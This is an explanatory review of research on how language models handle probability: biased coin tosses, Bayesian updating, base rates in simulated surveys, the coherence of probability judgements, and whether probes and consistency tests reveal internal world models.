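Models can also pick up odds from tosses in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, stating a coin's odds in the prompt had little effect on base models' next-word probabilities, but adding examples of its tosses moved them towards the right value. Three examples noticeably reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error, although 100 did not remove it completely.

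Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to such examples. One can picture the starting belief as a number of imaginary earlier tosses, with *α* heads and *β* tails. After *n* real tosses with *k* heads, the probability of heads on the next toss should be

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

A model might start with a 70% estimate for heads and give that belief the weight of ten tosses, so that *α* is 7 and *β* is 3. If the next ten tosses include two heads, the estimate should fall to 9/20, or 45%. After 100 tosses with 20 heads, it should be 27/110, or about 25%. A reasoner who began with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail would already reach 25% after the first ten tosses. A poor starting belief can therefore distort the estimate for a long time even if every update is correct.

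The researchers conclude that this is the models' main problem, and that their updating is broadly Bayesian. They tested the updating with sequences of 100 tosses in which the coin's probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit the models well, so the researchers added a discount factor, *γ*, which shrinks the weight of all earlier tosses with each new toss. At *γ* = 1, earlier tosses keep their full weight. The best fit was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its tuned version. Across all models, the values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

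With many of these values, a model forgets too much for its updating to count as roughly correct. After a long series of tosses, the new estimate is *γ* times the old one, plus 1 − *γ* if the latest toss was heads. A single head would therefore raise an estimate from 25% to 65% with the tuned Llama's value, and from 25% to 34% with the base Llama's. An ideal reasoner who had seen 50 tosses of an unchanging coin would move only to about 26%. Some forgetting is sensible when a coin can change, but nobody can estimate a coin's odds well from the last two tosses. The claim of roughly correct updating fits the models with values near 0.9 much better than the others. Tuning shortened the memory of Llama and Gemma but lengthened that of Mistral.

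### Knowledge, randomness or the link between them

For coins, dice and other simple distributions, these experiments mostly suggest that the problem lies in turning the odds into next-word probabilities. The models can usually state the odds, use them in a calculation and recognise tosses that do not fit them, but they do not give each possible answer the probability they have just described.

A lack of randomness is a less convincing explanation, although *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* locates the failure in generating random numbers. Jang and colleagues reply that the fault is "calibration, not randomness", because the software already makes a random draw at every token. Two results support their view. Capable models can use random strings to match the target odds without being given a random number, and the training described by Zhang, Baldelli, Arabi and their colleagues improved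 the draws by changing only the network's weights. Supplying a random number works because the model can then calculate one correct answer and no longer has to match its token probabilities to the odds.

For more complicated distributions, models sometimes don't know the odds either. The small Qwen2.5 model that Arabi and colleagues tested wrote down the wrong probabilities for distributions that it could name. If a model used such probabilities to convert a random number into an outcome, it would produce the wrong odds even with perfect arithmetic.

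## Are the base rates that models give accurate and consistent?

The odds of a fair coin follow from its definition, but people can learn most real-world frequencies only by counting. A base rate is how common an outcome is in a population before anything else is known about the case, such as the share of adults who rent their home. A model can give a base rate as a number or imply one through its outputs. For example, if a user asks it to invent a thousand people one at a time, the share of them who rent is an implied base rate.

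### A thousand people in coats

Zhao and colleagues had six models write image descriptions of a person wearing a coat. Each model wrote 1,000 descriptions, one per call. The prompt specified the proportions for sex and ethnicity, taken from the US Census Bureau. It also specified a bell curve for height, with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and seven equally common coat colours.

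| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| White | 57.5% | 41.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 70.5% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.1% | 6.5% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Black | 12.6% | 24.7% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
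| Other | 3.4% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 5.6 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 1.5 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Most common coat colour | 14% each | green, 54% | green, 28% | red, 39% | green, 96% | green, 55% | red, 54% |

GPT-4o missed the target for ethnicity by 39 points in total variation distance. A model that described only White people would have done hardly worse, missing by 42.5. GPT-4o described too few White people, no Hispanic people and five times too many Asian people. Qwen3 missed by only 7 points on ethnicity, but 71% of the people it described were women. The models erred in opposite directions on sex, so no single prejudice about who wears coats can explain the results.

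The average heights were only 2 to 4 cm too high, but they varied far too little. In a bell curve, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The target range was therefore about 149 to 189 cm, but nearly everyone Llama 3.3 described would have been between 171 and 174 cm.

The prompt stated every target, so these errors don't show that the models lacked knowledge of the population. They are another case of the knowing–doing gap, or at least of a model failing to follow numbers it was given.

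### Simulating an opinion poll

A model used in place of survey respondents usually has to supply the base rates itself. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer multiple-choice questions. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and from a new survey about which books people would read. The models either stated the percentage for each answer or wrote a list of 30 simulated answers. The researchers also read the next-word probabilities of three models.

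The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, in percentage points. The last column is for the next-word probabilities after the researchers adjusted the temperature.

| Model | Described percentages | List of 30 answers | Next-word probabilities | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 22.6 | 32.5 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-4 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 | 27.3 |
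| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 32.8 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 25.4 | 30.9 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 45.5 | 29.6 |

Dividing every question evenly among its answers would give an error of 36.3 points. All five models' descriptions had smaller errors than that, and all three sets of unadjusted next-word probabilities had larger ones. A very high temperature makes the probabilities even, so it could bring GPT-4's error down to about 36 even if the model knew nothing about public opinion. The adjusted error of 27.3 is well below that, so GPT-4's probabilities did contain information about which answers were more popular, but they were far too extreme.

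When models wrote a list instead of percentages, their error increased by 9% to 44%. Some of this increase is chance, because even 30 random draws from the correct distribution would miss it by 11.5 points on average. Such noise would add roughly 2 or 3 points to a model's own error, which is most of the increase for GPT-3.5 but only about a third of it for Opus.

The descriptions weren't especially good either. On the American questions, GPT-4 had an average error of 20.4 points, compared with 25.0 for people who guessed a group's answers. Meister and colleagues don't find it reassuring that GPT-4 did better, since people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party and nobody would base a survey on such guesses. The models also exaggerated group differences. For example, simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, compared with 33%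 for real Democrats.

### Do newer models do better?

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on human behaviour, including answers to a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale. In one task, a model predicted each person's answer from their age, sex and ethnicity. In another, it also saw the person's answers to the other 49 questions. The researchers combined the predictions into a distribution and compared it with the real one. They also separately asked the models to describe the distribution. The errors below are Wasserstein distances in steps on the scale, so 0.5 means the answers would have to move half a step on average to match the real distribution.

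| Model | Predicted from demographics | Described | Predicted from 49 other answers | Described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Given only demographics, the three general-purpose models were about twice as accurate when they described the distribution. This advantage disappeared when the prompts included 49 other answers. Real people's answers differ, so the prompts probably supplied the variety that the models had failed to produce.

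Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, was better at sampling answers from a distribution than at describing the distribution. Other models have shown the opposite gap. So a model can learn to reproduce a distribution without being able to report it.

Across nine tasks, answers from the leading general-purpose models had 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human answers, and Centaur's had 93%. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found a similar pattern in consumer surveys. Models reproduced how preferences changed between conditions, but did not reproduce the variability in how much people would buy or the unusually large purchases.

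Some of this narrowing comes from the task. If 60% of a group would say yes, "yes" is the best guess for every member, so a predictor that always makes the best guess would report that 100% said yes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary statistical predictors also narrowed the spread of survey answers, and that language models kept a more realistic diversity than those predictors did. A model asked to predict individuals may therefore do that well and still misrepresent the spread of answers in the population.

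The same tendency can make groups look more different than they are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had two Claude and two Llama models simulate respondents to an American survey and a survey of 63 countries. A person's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

Chen and colleagues call this stereotyping, but mode collapse could produce much of it. If 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size say yes, group membership explains 1% of the variation in the answers. A model that always gives each group's more common answer would have everyone in the first group say yes and everyone in the second say no, so group membership would explain all of the variation. The overall rate would still be 50%, so a check on the total would miss the problem. None of the four models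 predicted individual answers better than a table of what people with the same demographics usually say, and in the international survey they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this kind of baseline.

### How accurate are stated percentages?

Asking a model for the number directly avoids the problem of drawing samples, but the model can consistently give a wrong number. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had models state the distribution of answers to security surveys. Each model gave nearly the same distribution every time, but most of the distributions were far from the experts' real answers.

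*What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of models on daily habits, household finances and weather in the United States. Models had to estimate, for example, what percentile of the population someone who walks 6,000 steps a day is in. The true answers came from Fitbit activity trackers, census data and weather stations. GPT-4 Turbo missed by an average of 5 percentile points for habits, 11 for finances and 15 for weather. Gemini 1.0 Ultra missed by about 10 in all three areas, and GPT-3.5 by 20 to 26. Always answering "50th" would miss by 27 if the questions were spread from the 1st to the 99th percentile, as they were in the paper's tests of textbook distributions. If so, GPT-3.5 did little better than that on weather, while the other two models had learned something useful.

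GPT-4 Turbo's errors fell to between 3 and 6 points when the prompt supplied the mean and standard deviation and instructed it to assume a bell curve. That assumption was often wrong, since income, for instance, has a long tail of very high earners. Much of the original error must therefore have come from inaccurate estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

Tables of incomes and temperatures are easy to find online, so a model might do well just by remembering them. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) wrote 178 questions whose answers are harder to look up. They calculated averages from data on salaries, company finance and health, for groups defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions. For example, one answer is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level in a given range. Probably nobody had published that number, but someone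 who knows how weight varies with diabetes could estimate it.

The models gave a probability distribution for the average, which expressed their best estimate and their uncertainty. Most models' best estimates were about as accurate as the average of five real cases, and some were much worse. An average of five cases is a rough estimate. If weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people typically misses the true average by about 7 kg.

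The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini depended on the subject. Its estimate was more accurate than the average of five real cases for 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the salary questions. Compared with the average of 30 cases, it was more accurate for only 38% of the health questions and 9% of the salary questions, but still 51% of the finance questions. The finance result is probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes even an average of 30 companies unreliable. In every subject, combining the model's estimate with five cases was more accurate than using the cases alone about 70% of the time, so an inaccurate estimate could still be useful.

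All the model families tended to overestimate, and their confidence did not predict their accuracy well in two of the three subjects. Changing the temperature, the amount of reasoning or the wording of the request made little difference.

*Probing LLM World Models* (2025) found that the median of many estimates was more accurate than a single estimate for everyday quantities, and took the models' success as evidence of a world model. A median helps when some estimates are too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that all the estimates share, such as the overestimation that Renda, Ross and colleagues measured.

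### When plausible judgements contradict each other

These tests need a true answer, which often doesn't exist yet or would be expensive to obtain. Another approach is to check whether a model's judgements are compatible with one another. Suppose half the adults in a town are women, and a model judges that 20% of the women cycle to work, 30% of the men do, and 35% of all adults do. Each figure is plausible. Together they are impossible, because the overall rate has to be

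$$0.5\times 0.20+0.5\times 0.30=0.25$$

This is an application of the law of total probability. If the cases fall into separate groups *z* that together cover everyone, the probability of an outcome *X* is the average of its probabilities in the groups, weighted by the groups' sizes:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

At least one of the model's figures must be wrong, even if we never count the town's cyclists, because the true frequencies must satisfy the law and these figures don't. The test doesn't show which figure is wrong. Judgements that satisfy the rules of probability are called coherent.

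Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used related rules to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on events in 2025, which was still in the future. They chose 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England or two political developments. For each pair they asked separately about the single events and their combinations. One of the rules was

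$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

All four models broke the rules in the same way people do. When a formula had as many plus signs as minus signs, the errors mostly cancelled. With one extra positive term, as here, the result was usually above zero, and with two it was higher still. The larger models were more coherent.

One explanation is that people, and perhaps models, pull every judgement towards 50%. On this account, someone imagines *N* examples of an event with an underlying probability *θ*, then adds *β* imaginary cases for it and *β* against it. The average judgement is

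$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, a probability of 30% becomes 34%, 20% becomes 26%, and 50% stays the same. If a day has a 30% chance of rain and a 20% chance of being cold but dry, it has a 50% chance of being rainy or cold. But the reported judgements for the first two add up to 60%, so subtracting the 50% for "rainy or cold" leaves 10 percentage points instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this account for language models, but a rival theory, in which the errors come from random noise in judgement, predicts the same pattern, and their data can't distinguish between the two.

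### Coherence in seven recent models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability directly in seven models in October 2026. The groups were things that a model had to infer, such as whether a news source was careful or careless. In one problem, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance is

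$$0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374=0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He then compared the model's direct estimate of the overall chance with the figure implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a one-point change in probability counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

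Some gaps might arise only because a model's answers vary between requests. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted. The last two columns give the average error of the direct answer, also in log-odds, for problems with a gap of at most 0.1 and for those with a gap above 0.5.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error, small gap | Error, large gap |
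|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

The largest average gap among the models was about 4.5 times the smallest. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points, which is small enough for many purposes. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps changed about as much but did not average out to zero, so averaging would leave part of the inconsistency.

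The persistent gaps varied between problems and had little common direction, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove them. When the problem stated all the numbers and needed only a simple calculation, every model was nearly coherent. The gaps were largest when the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts that all had to be true. On these problems the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.16 for GPT.

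In every model, a larger gap went with a larger error, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a large gap were two to five times as far from the truth as those with a small one, though GPT had only two large gaps and Opus only four. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates of the same probability can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. The gap is still a useful warning, because a user can measure it without knowing the right answer. But the user can't tell from the gap alone which estimate to trust. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the combined figure was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

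Longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent answers. GPT used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. The sample had only 90 problems per model, and the models ran at different reasoning settings, so the ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain.

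### Coherent and still wrong

Making judgements coherent improves them, but only up to a point. Suppose a model gives a coin a 70% chance of heads and a 50% chance of tails. The total is 120%, so subtract 10 points from each to get 60% and 40%. If the true chance of heads is *p*, the squared errors before the correction add up to

$$(0.7-p)^2+(0.5-(1-p))^2=2(p-0.6)^2+0.02$$

After the correction, the squared errors add up to 2(*p* − 0.6)², which is 0.02 less than before, whatever the coin's true odds are. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that every incoherent set of judgements has a coherent replacement that is closer to the truth. But they also give 60% and 40% for a fair coin as an example of judgements that are coherent but wrong.

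A model's next-word probabilities always add up to 1, so a model passes that coherence test even if it gives heads 99% and tails 1%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that passes a set of coherence tests without providing any information about the text it labels. For every text with three possible labels, it gives each label a 1/3 probability of being right and a 2/3 probability of being wrong.

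The answers from the models that Potash tested carried some information, but even the coherent ones contained errors. Where the gap was at most 0.1, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of that error reflects disagreement about how often "usually" means, since a model can interpret the word differently and still be consistent.

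## Does a biased coin show that a model lacks a world model?

When a model answers "heads" to every request for a toss, it can seem to have no idea what a coin is. The reasoning behind that impression is short:

1. If a system represents a fair coin, it gives heads and tails equal probability when someone asks it for a toss.
2. Language models do not give them equal probability.
3. Therefore, language models do not represent a fair coin.

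The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A critic can then extend it by arguing that a coin is about the simplest chance process, so a system that can't represent one is unlikely to have a coherent model of anything harder. The second premise is true of most tuned models in single calls, though Gemini 3 Flash's 200 tosses were compatible with a fair coin. The first premise is much more doubtful.

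### The case for the inference

Zhao and colleagues come closest to arguing that a biased coin shows a model lacks a world model. They argue that a model that needs outside software to sample from even a basic distribution has learned "linguistic descriptions of randomness" without the competence that should go with them. Researchers have tried to get models to solve mathematical problems without a calculator, and they ask whether models can similarly sample without a software library. They add that researchers increasingly see the ability to simulate how the world changes as a requirement for general intelligence. A simulated world with weather and card games would have to produce chance events at about the right rates.

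The effect of wording strengthens their case, because something other than the coin's odds must be influencing the answers. A coin's odds are the same in Chinese and in Spanish, so a model with a stable representation of the coin should answer similarly in both. But GPT 5.1 was close to fair in Chinese and gave one side 98% of the time in Spanish. The models that Bigelow and colleagues tested mostly alternated when the stated odds were exactly 50%, but not at 49% or 51%.

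Biased coin tosses don't show that a model lacks a world model, because it might represent the odds and still not use them when it picks a side. Many models can state the odds, convert a random number they are given into a correct draw, and identify tosses that don't fit the odds.

### Three tasks with the same two answers

Wagner and Abend give a more basic reason to doubt the first premise. The right probability for "heads" depends on the task, even for a system that knows exactly how the coin behaves, for example that it lands heads 70% of the time.

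If the task is to continue a text, the model should match the distribution of text. Writers may mention heads more often than the coin lands heads, so the right figure could be 80%. If someone has tossed the coin out of sight and asks how it landed, the model should give the best guess, which is always heads, so the right figure is 100%. The right figure is 70% only if the task is to estimate the distribution of events.

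The second case is easy to check. A model that says "heads" with probability *h* is right with probability

$$0.7h+0.3(1-h)=0.3+0.4h$$

| How the model answers | Share of "heads" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always says heads | 100% | 70% |
| Matches the text | 80% | 62% |
| Matches the coin | 70% | 58% |
| Picks a side evenly | 50% | 50% |

A predictor whose answers match the coin's odds is 12 percentage points less accurate than one that always answers "heads". Its answers will match the odds only if it represents the odds correctly and draws its answers at random from them. A predictor that always answers "heads" isn't drawing at random, but it may still represent the odds correctly.

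Wagner and Abend give a similar example from grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model of text should give "are" a probability equal to how often it appears there. If a user asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" with a probability close to 100%, as long as "are" is the most frequent continuation. The two probabilities differ even though the model has made no mistake. Wagner and Abend therefore think many reports of overconfident models make a category error, because the researchers expected the probability of giving an answer to equal the probability that the answer is correct.

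Their argument is only a limited defence of biased answers. For a fair coin, every value of *h* gives an accuracy of 50%, so a predictor may always say "heads" but gains no accuracy by doing so. Many of the experiments also did not ask for a prediction. Zhao and colleagues told models to generate one random number from a named distribution, and the security guard in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* had to inspect each server with equal probability. A model that gives the most likely answer to such a request has failed the task.

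Wagner and Abend suggest that phrasing a prompt as a question pushes a model towards predicting a toss rather than simulating one, and mode collapse may be the best policy for prediction. If so, the model has misread the request or followed a habit from training, neither of which is a mistake about coins. The first premise would have to be that a system gives equal probabilities if it represents a fair coin, treats the request as a simulation and can turn the odds into next-word probabilities. Biased tosses show that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which one.

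### Asking for the odds instead

Wagner and Abend recommend that users ask the model to state the probabilities. With this method, the most accurate answer is also the honest one. Suppose a model states a probability *q* for heads and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between *q* and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. For the 70/30 coin, the average penalty is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$$

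If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model's expected squared error (its Brier score) is 0.30 if it states 100%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and lowest, at 0.21, if it states 70%. Training to reduce this error can therefore reward the right odds without encouraging the model to exaggerate them. When a user needs random behaviour, the model can state the odds and ordinary software can make the draw.

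Wagner and Abend themselves raise some of the practical objections to this method. Stated probabilities are often inaccurate, although they cite a study in which these were better calibrated than next-word probabilities. They consider the inaccuracy a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning that better training could correct, rather than a flaw in the method. The method is also unwieldy when the possible outputs are long, because nobody can list every story a model might write, with a probability for each. For such cases they suggest that the model reason in stages, for example by choosing a topic first and then writing about it.

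A stated probability is also weak evidence of a world model, because the language model may only be repeating a familiar fact. Tests that require it to use the odds in an unfamiliar problem are more informative.

### People toss badly too

People understand coins, but when they make up tosses they alternate too often and usually start with heads. The first premise is therefore false when applied to people.

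People fail to vary their answers properly when they should imitate a coin, and Wagner and Abend note that they also tend to add randomness to their choices when they are trying to predict. Someone who guesses heads for only 70% of the tosses of a 70/30 coin loses accuracy, even though they may know that heads is always the better guess.

A defender of the inference could fairly reply that people's invented tosses partly reflect a mistaken idea of chance, since people also judge sequences that alternate too often to be the most random. But this shows only that one part of a world model is flawed.

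The comparison with people doesn't fully excuse the models' errors, because a person has to make up a random sequence, while a network only has to give heads and tails equal probabilities for the software to draw from. People are still a counterexample to the first premise, because they can represent a coin without being able to produce random tosses themselves.

### Reading the board inside Othello-GPT

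Better evidence would have to come from tests designed to detect a world model, but researchers disagree about what such tests should measure. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) finds no agreed standard and adds that different tests can lead to different conclusions.

One approach is to look inside the network. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million simulated games, each written as a list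 of squares such as "E3, D3, C5", and gave it no information about the board, the colours or the rules. It learned to give a legal next move almost every time.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) reviews what researchers then found inside the network. Li and colleagues trained one probe per square to tell from the network's activity whether that square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes did poorly, but more powerful nonlinear ones were right about 98% of the time. Mitchell was unimpressed at first, because a powerful probe might itself work out the board from a record of the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" depending on whose turn it was, instead of black and white, and linear probes became 99.5% accurate.

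*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks these results against a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. Its figures imply that this baseline is right for roughly 80% of squares. The linear black-and-white probe was 74.5% accurate, so it is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe reached 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

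The network also uses this information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when researchers edited the activity that encoded the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. It also describes a less artificial case, in which researchers could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the activity of Llama 2.

Mitchell defines a world model as something that captures causal and abstract features of the world, is relevant to the system's tasks and doesn't take too much work to use, so a readable state alone isn't enough. A group of student researchers reported in 2024 that Othello-GPT works out the board from many local rules. For example, one of its artificial neurons responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and helps to mark three squares as "yours". Some of these rules contradict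 each other, but together they almost always give the right board. Such a collection could not easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board. Mitchell concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models is still missing. Most of the evidence in her review comes from small networks trained on a single game or task, so we can't infer much from it about what the much larger commercial models of late 2026 contain.

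Coin tosses barely test for a world model in this first sense. Othello-GPT passes if its move is legal, even if it chooses the same legal move every time. A model that always answers "heads" would pass too, because heads is always a legal result. To test whether a language model represents the coin internally, researchers could train a probe to read the stated odds from the network's activity, then edit that activity and see whether the answers change. Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained their probes to read the next toss, not the odds.

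### Equal odds from knowledge or from ignorance

Othello involves no chance, but the same approach works for processes that do. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on strings from partly random sources. Their simplest source repeats a three-symbol cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin.

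An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which position comes next. Each symbol rules out some positions and changes the probabilities of the rest. The resulting probabilities are the observer's belief state.

| Symbols seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random symbol | Chance that a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
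| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer predicts 50% in both the first and third rows, but for different reasons. The first prediction comes from ignorance, while the third comes after a 0 and a 1, when the observer knows that the coin decides the next symbol. A 50/50 output therefore doesn't prove that a system represents a coin.

Shai and colleagues could use a linear map to read the belief states from the internal activity of networks they trained on more complicated sources. For one source, the theory predicts that the belief states form an intricate fractal, and the same fractal appeared in the activity. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

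Another source produces two random symbols and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same odds for the next symbol, yet the network represented them differently. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-symbol odds much less well (0.31). The full pattern was missing from the last layer, which determines the output, and appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

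A network can therefore hold information about a random process that doesn't appear in its next-word probabilities, so a model's answer alone can't settle whether it lacks a world model. But these networks were small and weren't later trained as assistants, so the result doesn't show that a commercial model holds the right odds while it answers "heads".

### Does the same situation lead to the same answers?

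*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an unsound world model look sound. A second approach checks whether the model's outputs are consistent, without examining the network's internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to worlds with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model should allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. When two histories lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one history that it rules out after the other.

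Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss serious faults. In one example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, like a fair seven-sided die, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board and so has no world model.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for shortest routes, slightly altered shortest routes or random walks. All the networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the networks often allowed different continuations. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, they scored between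 0.05 and 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations.

These faults affected how well the networks handled detours. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and fewer than 10% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network, which had the most consistent map, still completed 97% of its trips when half the turns were random detours. Language models showed a similar gap between task performance and consistency. GPT-4 solved every one of a set of seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

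A fair coin is a very small world of this kind. It has one state, because earlier tosses make no difference, and both sides are always possible. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, so a model that gives heads 98% of the time passes and one that gives heads 99.5% of the time fails. A biased model therefore fails this test only if it almost never gives one of the sides, as happens with some tuned models.

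GPT-4's alternation is a clearer failure. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that it gave only tails after a single heads and only heads after a single tails, although each toss should be independent of the last. Llama 3 responded almost the same way to both histories. People alternate only about 60% of the time when they write out tosses, so imitating them doesn't fully explain GPT-4's behavior. The alternation is some evidence that GPT-4 has an inconsistent model of coin tossing, at least when it writes lists. However, Vafa and colleagues designed their test for worlds without chance, and they name that restriction as its main limitation.

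### From planets to new tasks

A model might also behave consistently on one task but fail to use the same knowledge on another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training a model briefly on a new task and examining how it generalised. They first trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance:

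$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The network's predictions fitted a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of these formulas left out distance. In Othello, models later trained to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal next moves. The models had apparently kept only the information needed for their original task.

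*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the planetary failure to the experiment's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues supplied continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. The new network represented the shape of each planet's ellipse, as Kepler did, when it could use the last 100 positions, and represented Newton's forces almost exactly when it could use only the last two. The Kepler version predicted distant positions more accurately.

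A network that fails a test for one world model may have learned another that suits its training task better. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the original problem, but the same point applies to coins. A base model that gives heads a 70% probability may be quite a good model of how people write about tosses.

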